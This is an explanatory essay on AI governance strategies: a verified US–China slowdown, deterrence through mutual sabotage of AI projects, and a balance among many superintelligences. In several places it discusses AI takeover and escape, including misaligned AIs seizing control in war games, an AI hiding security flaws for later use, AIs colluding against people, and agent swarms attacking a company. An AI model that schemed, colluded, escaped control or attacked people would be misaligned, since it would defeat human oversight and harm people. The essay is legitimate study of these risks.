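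The reply to the sceptic on Mowshowitz's post puts the chance that Plan A's deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040 at about 50 per cent. If the deal began in 2030 and the risk was the same every year, that would be about 7 per cent a year. An agreement with that yearly risk would have about a one in eight chance of lasting thirty years. This favours a plan that can finish its work in a decade, but a halt could be more or less fragile than Plan A's deal. Its simpler rules might make it sturdier, but its smaller benefits might make people give up on it sooner.

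Other dangers grow with time. A secret project would get closer to success, and training methods would improve until training needed far fewer chips. Alexander also counts the disasters AI might help prevent among the dangers of waiting. Nobody can calculate in advance when these dangers will outweigh the value of another year's research, but he thinks people should wait decades at most.

Kokotajlo says he might prefer a halt if he were convinced that countries could make stable agreements lasting decades. If a ten-year slowdown required simply trusting the Chinese government, he would want to go faster. He and supporters of a halt therefore disagree about politics as well as about whether AIs can be trusted to help with alignment.

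### The alternatives without a deal

The scenario also includes short accounts of what might happen if the United States made no agreement with China. Each course of action is labeled with a letter.

| Plan | What the United States does | Time it gains for safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Coordinated slowdown** | Makes a deal that each country can verify | About a decade, or longer if needed |
| **B: Fight China** | Slows its own companies somewhat and sabotages Chinese AI to stay ahead | More than its existing lead, if the sabotage works |
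| **C: Burn the lead** | Regulates its companies only as much as it can without falling behind China | A few months |
| **D: Race** | Lets its companies automate AI research as fast as they can | Almost none |

Under Plan C, a careful government would have to stop being careful once China got close. Plan B might extend the deadline, but at the risk of war. In the short scenarios for B, C and D, the United States and China negotiate, but the talks fail because the United States will not let China verify American compliance. According to the paper, the difference between a decade and a few months depends largely on whether the leading country will submit to inspection.

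The authors put the chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it at between 5 and 20 per cent. Even if they do, Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. This is higher than the 10 per cent risk of extinction that Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable in their case for a halt. Kokotajlo argues that the other plans that lead to superintelligence are worse. He thinks AIs would more likely than not turn against people under current conditions. All these numbers are personal judgements, and they support Plan A over a race more than over a halt.

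The team has also tested its ideas in about 100 war games, in which players act as governments, companies and AIs. The standard version begins when companies are a few months from automating AI research. The players usually race and end up with superintelligent AIs that could easily take over if they were misaligned. Several times the United States and China agreed to shut everything down after an AI escaped, but the agreement usually came too late.

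About ten games began with the two countries already willing to try something like Plan A, and these went much better on average, though some still failed. In about two games, the countries cut the computing power available for AI development but couldn't see how anyone used the rest. They made little progress on alignment, a new government abandoned the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over. In another game, the AIs were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

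These games are more useful for finding ways to fail than for measuring how likely each one is. Players decided whether the AIs were aligned, and the better results came from games that assumed the hardest political step at the start. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the plan's six authors and chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says in a comment reproduced by Mowshowitz that partial versions of Plan A could still achieve a good deal, provided they kept its core of verification and very strong transparency. The failed attempts to limit computing power fit this opinion, because they left out the transparency.

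### "Selective optimism"

Richard Ngo, who debated pivotal acts with Yudkowsky in 2021, helped critique the plan before publication. In his essay *Selective Optimism*, he describes it as an optimistic forecast. Its authors assume that some things go well and predict the rest, which makes it hard for readers to tell what the authors want. For example, the plan has a handover in 2040, but Ngo would prefer a slower one, and according to Mowshowitz, so would the authors.

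Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, makes a similar complaint. He thinks that mixing descriptions, predictions and recommendations in one detailed story can make it seem more coherent than it is. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, which quotes him, replies that planning is valuable even though events will never follow the plan exactly. That is true, but readers still need to know which parts to argue for.

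Kokotajlo accepts that the team could have been clearer about which parts of the scenario it recommends and which it only predicts. He says the team wants governments to follow the main recommendations, and nearly everything else is what it expects to happen if they do. For example, Americans in the story receive larger payments than foreigners. He expects this but would prefer equal payments in the long run. A supplement to the scenario lists which parts are recommendations and which are predictions.

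Ngo also advised the authors to remove the dates. Mowshowitz answers that a story needs dates, and that critics would have mocked a plan without them. He is probably right about the critics, but the date in the title is misleading as a recommendation, because the authors would wait longer if alignment remained unsolved.

A more important criticism concerns the race with China. Ngo expects AI to disrupt each country so much that domestic politics may matter more than international rivalry. Mowshowitz thinks officials in Washington would dismiss any plan that did not assume mutual distrust. Kokotajlo has moved towards Ngo's position and wishes the story had begun with the United States regulating its own companies, then asking China to do the same. Amodei proposes a similar order, starting with his own company.

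Kokotajlo thinks China would take an American offer more seriously if the United States had already made some sacrifices. Starting at home would also be quicker. In the published story, the deal begins in 2029. He thinks there is at least an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by then, so the deal could easily come too late.

As a first step, he suggests the government require AI companies to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research and training, which he thinks now take perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. The United States might not lose much of its lead, because he believes Chinese companies get many of their ideas from American ones and would slow down too. He calls these ideas tentative, and the most doubtful is that Chinese companies would also slow down. If they could make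 progress without copying, an American slowdown would help them catch up before any agreement was reached.

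## The case for deterrence by threat of sabotage

A halt and Plan A both need the United States and China to sign an agreement. Supporters of deterrence think the two countries might restrain each other without one, because each can sabotage the other's attempt to build superintelligence and has strong reasons to do so. *Superintelligence Strategy* made this case in March 2025 and called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. In Carlsmith's terms, the world would avoid the alignment problem as long as the threats worked.

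### Why a rival's project looks like a threat

*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article for TIME, describes a scenario in which China overtakes American laboratories and comes close to AI that can improve itself. The United States would have two reasons to worry. If China kept control of the resulting system, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to overpower everyone else. If China lost control, the AI would threaten Americans as much as Chinese. An American president would therefore be about as alarmed whether the Chinese engineers seemed highly competent or careless.

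In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect the danger to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research without human help and a small lead quickly grows. The leading country could then design new weapons faster than anyone could respond. Promises of good behaviour wouldn't help much, since American promises wouldn't reassure Russia, for example.

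Under MAIM, the threatened country acts before its rival finishes the project. It might begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest measures gives the rival a chance to back down.

The three call this the default regime because the motives and most of the means already exist. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on foreign technology, and military cyber units prepare attacks on it. AI projects are also easy targets. They depend on billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and most laboratories have weak security.

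If countries do nothing to manage this situation, it could easily lead to a war that nobody planned. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore recommends that they discuss which activities would provoke an attack, make the steps of escalation clear, avoid fortifying their projects in alarming ways and gradually accept inspections. Oscar Delaney, a researcher on AI policy, points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that this case for deterrence combines a prediction with a recommendation. Someone could accept the prediction that countries will sabotage each other's projects and still think the sabotage would be a disaster.

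### When holding back pays

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but if they play the game only once, they end up sabotaging each other. MAIM's supporters hope that countries won't race if they expect to be sabotaged.

A small game with invented figures shows when that could happen. Two states each choose whether to race for superintelligence or hold back, and the present situation counts as 0 for both. A state gains 100 if it is first to a superintelligence that stays under control, and loses 100 if its rival comes to dominate it. Any superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, in which case both states lose 100. If both projects survive, each is equally likely to finish first. Each state tries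 to sabotage any project the other starts, and loses nothing by trying. A state that loses its project to sabotage loses 20.

| What happens | Payoff with no sabotage | Payoff if sabotage works 70% of the time | Payoff if sabotage works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This state races and its rival holds back | 80 | 10 | −10 |
| This state holds back and its rival races | −100 | −30 | −10 |
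| Both states race | −10 | −19 | −20 |

Without sabotage, racing is better for each state whatever its rival does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. The same is true if sabotage works 70 per cent of the time. Holding back becomes better, whatever the rival does, once sabotage works just over 80 per cent of the time.

That is a demanding standard, because a state must notice the project in time, decide to attack and succeed. If it has a 90 per cent chance at each step, the project fails only 73 per cent of the time.

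If both states thought a superintelligence had a 40 per cent chance of escaping control, a 70 per cent chance of successful sabotage would be enough to make them hold back. Root likewise finds that shared risks of catastrophe could create the conditions for cooperation. A harsher penalty would also make less reliable sabotage sufficient. If a state that lost its project lost 100 instead of 20, sabotage would only have to work half the time, but imposing a penalty that large would mean attacking much more than the project.

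Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If so, the penalty in the game would fall from 20 to zero, and a state whose rival held back would always gain by racing. The objection is weaker if holding back means giving up only the attempt at superintelligence, because a country that kept its ordinary AI industry would still have data centres to lose.

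MAIM therefore works only under four conditions:

- Each state can see a rival's attempt in time.
- It can stop the attempt.
- The rival believes that it would try.
- Both know roughly which activities would provoke an attack.

### Seeing the attempt and drawing the line

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an intelligence recursion. They say most projections put months or years between its start and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that a recursion might move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond, and that a line drawn so late leaves little margin for error.

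The line is also hard to draw because AI's contribution to AI research grows gradually. A country could approach full automation in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. If Lifland and colleagues' forecast of automated research in 2027 is right, governments have little time left to decide which step is too far.

Even developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and they often find ways to make it more capable after training. A foreign government has to judge the same model from a distance. This difficulty is Jason Ross Arnold's main objection to deterrence in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Good spies might not solve it, because governments also have to understand what their spies find. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence,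 so they could follow American progress closely and still not realise that it threatened them.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, but have not said how destructive it would have to be. Nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. This is good evidence that a vague threat can deter. However, a country would notice if its grid failed and could still retaliate, whereas if it is slow to recognise a recursion, it may no longer be able to respond.

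Inspections would make it easier to see a rival's progress, and *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of sabotage to give countries the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a country needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries could rely on espionage at first, but then the plan depends on spies being able to track a rival's progress well enough when the arrangement is newest and least stable.

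MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, for example at making advanced chips or collecting large numbers of them in data centres, which other countries could see more easily. But a country that stayed behind such a line would give up much useful AI, so this version of deterrence is close to a halt enforced by threats.

### Stopping the attempt

Even if a government detects a project in time, it may only be able to delay it. Developers monitor training closely, so they would probably notice interference and could restore an earlier version of the model. The best-known cyberattack on physical equipment, the Stuxnet worm, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. AI chips are also spread across many sites and owners. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects,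 but both projects continued at a slower pace.

Physical attacks would do more damage, but there are many targets. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND and one of Rehman's co-authors, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. A country that expects sabotage has to spend money and effort on protection, which leaves less for research. If it refuses to negotiate and keeps fortifying its data centres, other countries learn how serious it is. Delaney adds that China might only have to claim it had planted a hidden flaw in an American model. The American military might then hesitate to use the model for anything important.

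These are good reasons to expect a delay, and a delay may be valuable. But the threat of sabotage deters a state only if it makes racing not worthwhile, and a state that expects to win permanent dominance may race even if sabotage would delay it by a year.

The threat could also become more dangerous as defences improve. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, leaving missile strikes as the only threat, the situation would be dangerously unstable. This is why MAIM's supporters want projects to stay somewhat vulnerable. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should build data centres in remote places, where attacks would kill fewer people, and should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity.

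### Whether a state would attack

The risk of escalation makes it hard to threaten an attack convincingly. China might reasonably fear that striking American data centres would start a nuclear war, and the United States might assume China was bluffing, because it has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

Delaney estimates that, if the United States leads, there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance of the whole sequence. The figures are personal judgements, but they are a useful warning against treating MAIM as the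 default, because a sequence of steps that each seem likely can still be unlikely overall.

The first step depends on what an AI lead could do against a country with nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon thinks it could do less than MAIM's supporters fear. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that a country without advanced AI would still have many ways to maintain its nuclear threat. It could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or respond to better missile defences by smuggling small nuclear devices into enemy cities. An attacker would have to destroy almost all of the country's weapons in an operation nobody could rehearse, so an AI lead would not make it safe to invade a nuclear power.

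If leaders found Fearon convincing, they would have less reason to race or to attack a rival that did. But his argument does not cover the danger of an AI escaping control, and he says he has no considered view on it. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. Leaders who feared a disarming strike might attack even if such a strike was technically impossible.

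Mazarr finds little sign so far that either American or Chinese leaders expect a sudden strategic defeat. But *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, urges the United States to run an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's expectation that security experts will come to consider sabotage, although planning for an attack is far from being willing to carry one out. Attacks on data centres have also become less hypothetical since March 2026, when Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

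### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. In both cases, rivals who do not trust each other hold back because each can do the other great harm. Hendrycks and Khoja note that MAD has worked even though its theoretical assumptions have never held perfectly.

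MAIM differs from MAD mainly in when a country has to act. Under MAD, a country threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The attack would be unmistakable, and a country whose weapons can survive it has no need to strike first. Under MAIM, a country has to stop a project before it succeeds, using uncertain evidence about what the project will become, because it may be too late by the time the country is certain.

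Mazarr therefore says that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of Cold War deterrence, which relied on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. He and his RAND colleagues feared that each country would watch the other's research with near-paranoia and might start a war over a misunderstanding.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They say the complaint that retaliation is unreliable doesn't apply, since MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. They also argue that sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who carried it out, because the risk of losing the project is the same. They attribute instability to the race to superintelligence and say it would exist without MAIM. However, the Iranian comparison is less reassuring than they suggest, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

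Proponents of MAIM are right that a race would tempt countries to attack whether or not anyone endorsed it. But governments still have to decide whether to leave their projects vulnerable. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and that American systems be made harder to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and say explicitly that their strategy would not restrict the pace of AI progress.

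The choice depends on which danger seems worse. Resilience makes attacks less useful, which appeals to people who mainly fear a war between great powers. But it also protects the projects most likely to lose control of superintelligence, which is a serious drawback for people who mainly fear that outcome.

### Making a lead less frightening

A leading country could also try to convince its rivals that it would not use superintelligence to destroy them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might do this. They define restraint as deciding not to threaten an adversary's survival even if AI made that easy, and they call what the adversary fears "trampling".

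One difficulty is that a promise made today would have to hold after the balance of power had changed completely. A financial penalty that seems enormous now might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger. Intentions can also change. The president who makes the promise may leave office or become more aggressive once domination is possible. Patell and Guest call these the power shift and type shift problems.

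Public promises are therefore weak evidence of a government's intentions. Breaking one normally damages a government's reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States. An aggressive government could make the same promises as a peaceful one and wait until it was strong enough to ignore them.

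Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make trampling very difficult or impossible. For example, the United States might write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern its AI models' behaviour. Delaney discusses a strong version, in which an AI would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build a successor without the same safeguard. He doubts the United States would want to bind itself so tightly.

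These measures would probably not completely reassure a rival that was certain the United States was about to gain overwhelming power. Patell and Guest think reassurance would be easier in practice, because rivals would be unsure whether such an advantage was possible, whether the United States would gain it and whether the United States would use it to trample them. If a rival gave each of these a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, it would see a one in eight chance of being trampled. A promise that halved the chance of the United States misusing its advantage would reduce this to one in sixteen. That might be enough to prevent a war even if the rival remained suspicious. The promise might also only have to last until the rival caught up.

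This is a reasonable way to reduce the risk of war, but it conflicts with MAIM. A rival that no longer fears domination has less reason to sabotage the leading project, so the leader has less reason to slow down. Restraint also does nothing to prevent loss of control. A government could sincerely promise never to use its superintelligence against anyone and then fail to stop the AI from acting on its own.

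### What deterrence leaves undone

Hendrycks and Khoja, who support MAIM, hope that it would hold off superintelligence "for some years", until countries could move to a more stable arrangement with better verification. Someone would still have to learn how to make superintelligence safe.

The threat of sabotage wouldn't do much to encourage that work. It could discourage an especially reckless method, such as an intelligence recursion, but a country that fears domination has as much reason to attack a rival's perfectly aligned project as a badly aligned one. It might have more, since its rival could reliably use the aligned AI. Solving alignment would not make a laboratory any safer from sabotage unless foreign governments could also be sure that nobody would use its AI against them.

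This is why even the supporters' preferred path leads back to an agreement. In Delaney's account, the United States and China would increase their AI capabilities slowly and together, under a continuing threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence could lead naturally to such an agreement, because wary rivals will accept limits only if they can detect and stop cheating. The threat would then serve much the same purpose as mutually assured compute destruction does in Plan A.

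If no agreement followed, governments would have to keep finding and disrupting new projects. Each attack would carry some risk of war, and governments would have more places to watch as training became cheaper.

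## The case for a lasting balance among many superintelligent systems

States would threaten sabotage before anyone had superintelligence, whereas a balance among superintelligent systems would have to last after they were built. People who favour such a balance think the main danger is that one actor, human or machine, gains a decisive strategic advantage. If many systems of similar strength existed side by side, each would have to consider how the others would respond, so none could take over or dictate to the rest. A world in which several actors hold comparable power in this way is called multipolar.

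Of the six routes, this one interferes least with AI development, because nobody has to halt or slow it. Safety has to come from the systems restraining each other.

### Why people want more than one

Some people favor a balance because they fear a single ruler. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a state with a decisive advantage could turn a world of independent countries into a hierarchy with itself at the top. An AI that escaped human control might take that place instead. Solving alignment would remove only the danger of an escaped AI. It could make the danger of a dominant state worse, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence would carry out any order a dictator gave. People with this fear therefore want power spread out even if alignment turns out to be easy.

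The other motive is that alignment may be unreliable. In *The polarity problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one of them defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and those might be enough to protect people, much as small countries gain influence by joining coalitions. *The polarity problem* tentatively concludes that many superintelligences would be safer than one, unless they fought constantly and people died as bystanders.

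This comparison assumes that each AI succeeds or fails independently of the others. In practice, developers use similar training methods and copy each other's ideas, so one flaw could affect nearly every system. If the 10 per cent is the chance that the shared methods work at all, a hundred systems give people the same 10 per cent chance as one.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, describes a version that developers could build on purpose. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, he compares humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can't tell honest candidates from schemers, but could ask them to criticise each other. Developers could train some AIs only to find and patch security flaws, and reward them for each flaw they report. An AI with secret ambitions might prefer to save a flaw for later use, but it would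 lose the reward if a competing AI reported the flaw first.

Karnofsky sees two main ways for this to fail. The AIs might cooperate with each other against people, or their arguments might become too hard for people to judge. The swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that AIs of similar design can already work together in ways nobody requested. Developers could make cooperation harder by using systems that differ considerably. But *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) points out that rivalry is also risky, because if two misaligned AIs were competing, one might move against humans early to get ahead of the other.

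### The strategy-stealing assumption

Even if some of the systems are aligned, they have to avoid losing ground to the rest. The best-known argument that they could comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. It builds on an earlier argument by Jessica Taylor and goes as follows:

1. People with aligned AI control 99 per cent of the world's resources, and an unaligned AI controls the other 1 per cent.
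2. The people divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI.
3. Whatever the unaligned AI could do to gain influence, each group can have its own AI do the equivalent.
4. No group is at a disadvantage, so each can expect to end up with as much influence as the unaligned AI.
5. Together, the groups can expect to keep 99 per cent of the influence over the long-run future.

Step 3 is the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a proof that the first player in certain board games could copy any winning strategy the second player had. Similarly, if an unaligned AI makes money by trading shares, an aligned AI can trade the same way and put the money in a different bank account. Christiano says the influence has to be "flexible", because people don't yet know what they want from the distant future and need resources they can use for almost anything.

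Under this assumption, whoever starts with the most has the advantage. A majority can copy a minority's strategy of working only with allies, but the minority has too few allies to copy the majority's. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, a tenth of the systems are aligned, so the same reasoning would give humanity's allies only about a tenth of the influence. That might be enough if the other nine-tenths left people alone.

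Christiano considers the assumption plausible enough to use as a default, without claiming to have proved it, and lists eleven exceptions. The most important is a failure of alignment. If people can build very capable AIs but can't align them, an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips can gain influence by building a smarter AI with the same goal, while people can't build one that shares their goals. The argument therefore depends on people being able to align AIs about as capable as the unaligned ones.

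Several of the other exceptions would apply even if alignment were solved:

| Source of the unaligned AI's advantage | A strategy that people could not copy |
|---|---|
| Humans are fragile | Threaten to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems that people need |
| Humans are open to manipulation | Change what a person wants, and so change what that person's aligned AI does |
| Simple ideas spread more easily | Win converts to a crude ideology while subtler values struggle to compete |
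| Threats work better for those with less to lose | Control 1 per cent of resources, and threaten to destroy everything unless given half |
| Caution is expensive | Use a productive technology that might destroy the world |

Some of these problems have unpleasant solutions. People could avoid manipulation by cutting themselves off from almost everyone. Christiano thinks aligned AIs could also put humans into storage and revive them after the danger passed. He expects that most people would hate this and that it almost certainly won't be necessary.

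The threats in the table also show a limit of Taylor's proof, which covers contests for a fixed prize. If one side can destroy part of the prize, the side that cares less about the damage has an advantage. One reader also objected that copying an opponent's strategy fails if that strategy is to strike first. Christiano argues only that an equally good strategy exists, so nobody has to wait and copy an opponent. But a majority that doesn't know it has an enemy won't use that strategy, and an unaligned AI with 1 per cent of the world's resources would have good reason to hide.

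Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, raised a different objection. An AI that accepts correction has to respect its user's mistakes, which puts it at a disadvantage against an unaligned AI that pursues its own goals and can exploit those mistakes. Christiano answered that the user would tell the AI to make money and keep the user in control of it, and would let the AI work out how instead of giving detailed orders such as "start a car company". This makes the aligned AI more competitive, but it also requires more of alignment, because the AI has to understand what staying in control means in situations its user can't follow. Any remaining disadvantage could also compound over time.

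Dai suggested that strategy-stealing is better seen as a goal than an assumption, and Christiano agreed that the goal needed its own name. Dai thought that if the goal proved too hard to reach, people might do better to seek a large enough advantage to stop unaligned AIs, or to have governments work together to stop them. Those alternatives resemble a pivotal act and a halt, respectively.

### Whether defenders could keep up

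Strategy-stealing protects people only if matching an attacker's resources is enough to survive an attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein examine this with a simple model of two AIs that use three lengths of time. The lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. The attack time is how long the first needs to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival, and the defence time is how long the second needs to prepare a defence that would stop it. One AI ends up alone if

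attack time < lag + defence time.

If the second AI is 60 days behind the first, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3, then the first AI strikes almost two months before the second could be ready. If the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30, but a defence still takes 3, the second AI finishes its defence after 18 days and both survive. The speed at which an AI grows from its first version to a dangerous one does not matter in this model if it is the same for both.

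The formula gives the attacker an advantage, since the defender has to make up for the lag as well as prepare. Attackers also seem to have the advantage in cybersecurity when both sides spend little. If each side can afford to find only one flaw in a large system, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker gets in. With enough money the defender can find and fix nearly all the flaws, so the advantage may reverse. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally consider it fairly likely that attacks will take less time than defences, and also fairly likely that attacks will take less time than the lag. Either would leave a single winner. They think a world of many superintelligences would be safer, but their estimates suggest that it may not come about unless people work towards it.

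The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, treats the overall balance between attack and defence as an open question. It cites one study in which attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and AI may increase it. An advantage in one field matters more than the average across all fields would suggest, because an attacker needs only one way to win. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, from the Existential Risk Observatory, calls this the "single domain theorem". If five kinds of attack could each end in a takeover, and people had an independent 95 per cent chance of stopping each, they would stop all five only 77 per cent of the time.

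The Observatory also notes that defenders usually have to obey the law. A rogue AI could break into servers, steal money and hire people under false names, while an aligned AI would need permission to enter anyone else's computer. If a hostile AI gained power without breaking any law, the defender might have no legal way to stop it. Defenders would also have some advantages, such as public trust, legitimate funds and help from the authorities. The Observatory does not think anyone knows which side would win.

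Steven Byrnes, who doubts that well-behaved AGIs could reliably protect people from dangerous ones, worries particularly about an AI that starts a nuclear war. Human attackers usually want to live in the world they conquer. An AI that didn't need crops or clean air could use weapons that would be useless to a human conqueror. Past wars are therefore a poor guide to whether defence against such an AI would succeed.

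A balance also depends on what each side believes about its rivals' strength. Inspectors can count missiles, but as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is hard to count, and tests of its abilities are often wrong. Two countries might therefore each go to war expecting to win.

### If every system obeys its owner

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, argues that solving alignment might not prevent disaster. He expects the first AGIs to follow orders, because that seems easier than giving them good values and because the people who build them like being in charge. He also expects progress to be gradual, so no early AGI could do anything like melting the world's GPUs. A weaker attempt to stop rival projects might fail or start a nuclear war, and the people in control might not dare to try.

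If nobody stops the spread of AGI, more and more people will own one that can improve itself. Herd fears that somebody will eventually order theirs to hide, build factories underground or in space, and develop weapons until it can win. Every owner would know that the others could do this, so each would be tempted to attack first. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once, with more players joining all the time.

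One reader thought Herd's argument contradicted itself, because if a pivotal act is too difficult, attacking first shouldn't win either. The reply was that an attack can be possible but extremely bloody, so a responsible group might refuse to carry it out, leaving it to the most ruthless owner. This rescues the argument only if abilities advance far enough for a ruthless attack to work but not a more careful one.

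Other readers expected superhuman advice to help, since an AI that followed orders could still warn its owner that an attack would end badly for everyone. Superhuman advice could prevent wars that start from a misunderstanding, but it would do less to stop an owner willing to accept terrible losses, or one whose AI correctly advised that attacking first was safest.

After these discussions, Herd concluded that people could probably survive if only a handful of superintelligences existed and a few governments controlled them. The nine countries with nuclear weapons have so far avoided nuclear war with each other. He doesn't think the arrangement would last indefinitely unless the AIs found ways of cooperating that nobody has yet thought of.

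The risk of an attack depends heavily on the number of owners. Suppose, for illustration, that each owner has a 0.1 per cent chance every year of launching a successful attack. With five owners, the chance of one is about 0.5 per cent a year and about 39 per cent over a century. With 200 owners, it is about 18 per cent in the first year alone. A small group might therefore have decades to find something better. Herd hopes that it would use its AGIs to enforce a worldwide ban on new ones, share the benefits widely enough for other governments to accept this, and then work on giving an AI good values. He sees a balance as a temporary step towards a halt.

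### Losing control without a takeover

People might also lose control even if no AI attacked anyone. Andrew Critch tells several versions of this story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Some companies adopt software that can do their managers' jobs, and the rest fall behind. Automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other, faster than any bank or regulator can follow. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can show a court that they are doing harm. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need.

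Critch changes the details to show how little they matter. Engineers might lose their jobs before managers do, or the banks might automate and keep up. If one country regulates the companies strictly, its economy falls behind that of a country with looser rules. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest carry on and the straggler soon catches up. Aligning or closing a single company would have little effect, because competition would push another into its place. Critch would therefore try to reduce the competitive pressure as well as improve the individual AIs.

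An obvious objection is that an aligned company could automate just as thoroughly and compete just as well, without helping to use up the oxygen its shareholders breathe. This is a good objection to the story as Critch tells it, because its companies end up with opaque goals that nobody chose, which is a failure of alignment. But even companies that served their owners faithfully could overuse shared resources, as companies already do when they pollute. Governments would have to stop them, and would need enough power to do so.

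*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why governments might lose both the power and the motive to serve their citizens. Economies and states serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can function without them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. A government that raises most of its money by taxing workers has to keep them reasonably content. If it could tax AI companies instead, and AI did the work of its officials and soldiers, it would have less reason to care what citizens wanted.

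In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but no longer have much say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. They conclude that making each AI follow its developer's intentions isn't enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would. Either outcome could happen even if a balance of power held among AIs or their owners, because most people wouldn't be part of that balance.

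Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts describe pressures that reinforce each other but almost none that push back, so societies drift into catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to organise, protest and change course as they see what is happening, perhaps well before the technology arrives. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the decline is inevitable, but Jedlička predicts upheaval rather than safety. Resistance would also have to come early, because strikes achieve little once employers no longer need the workers.

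### Three ways to strengthen the balance

The least demanding proposal is to develop defensive technology first. Its best-known advocate is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who worries about concentrated power as well as rogue AI. Vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software make attacks harder without giving anyone control over anyone else. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* similarly argues for having protection ready before a dangerous technology matures, because nobody can reliably predict how the technology will develop, and attackers who expect to fail may not try.

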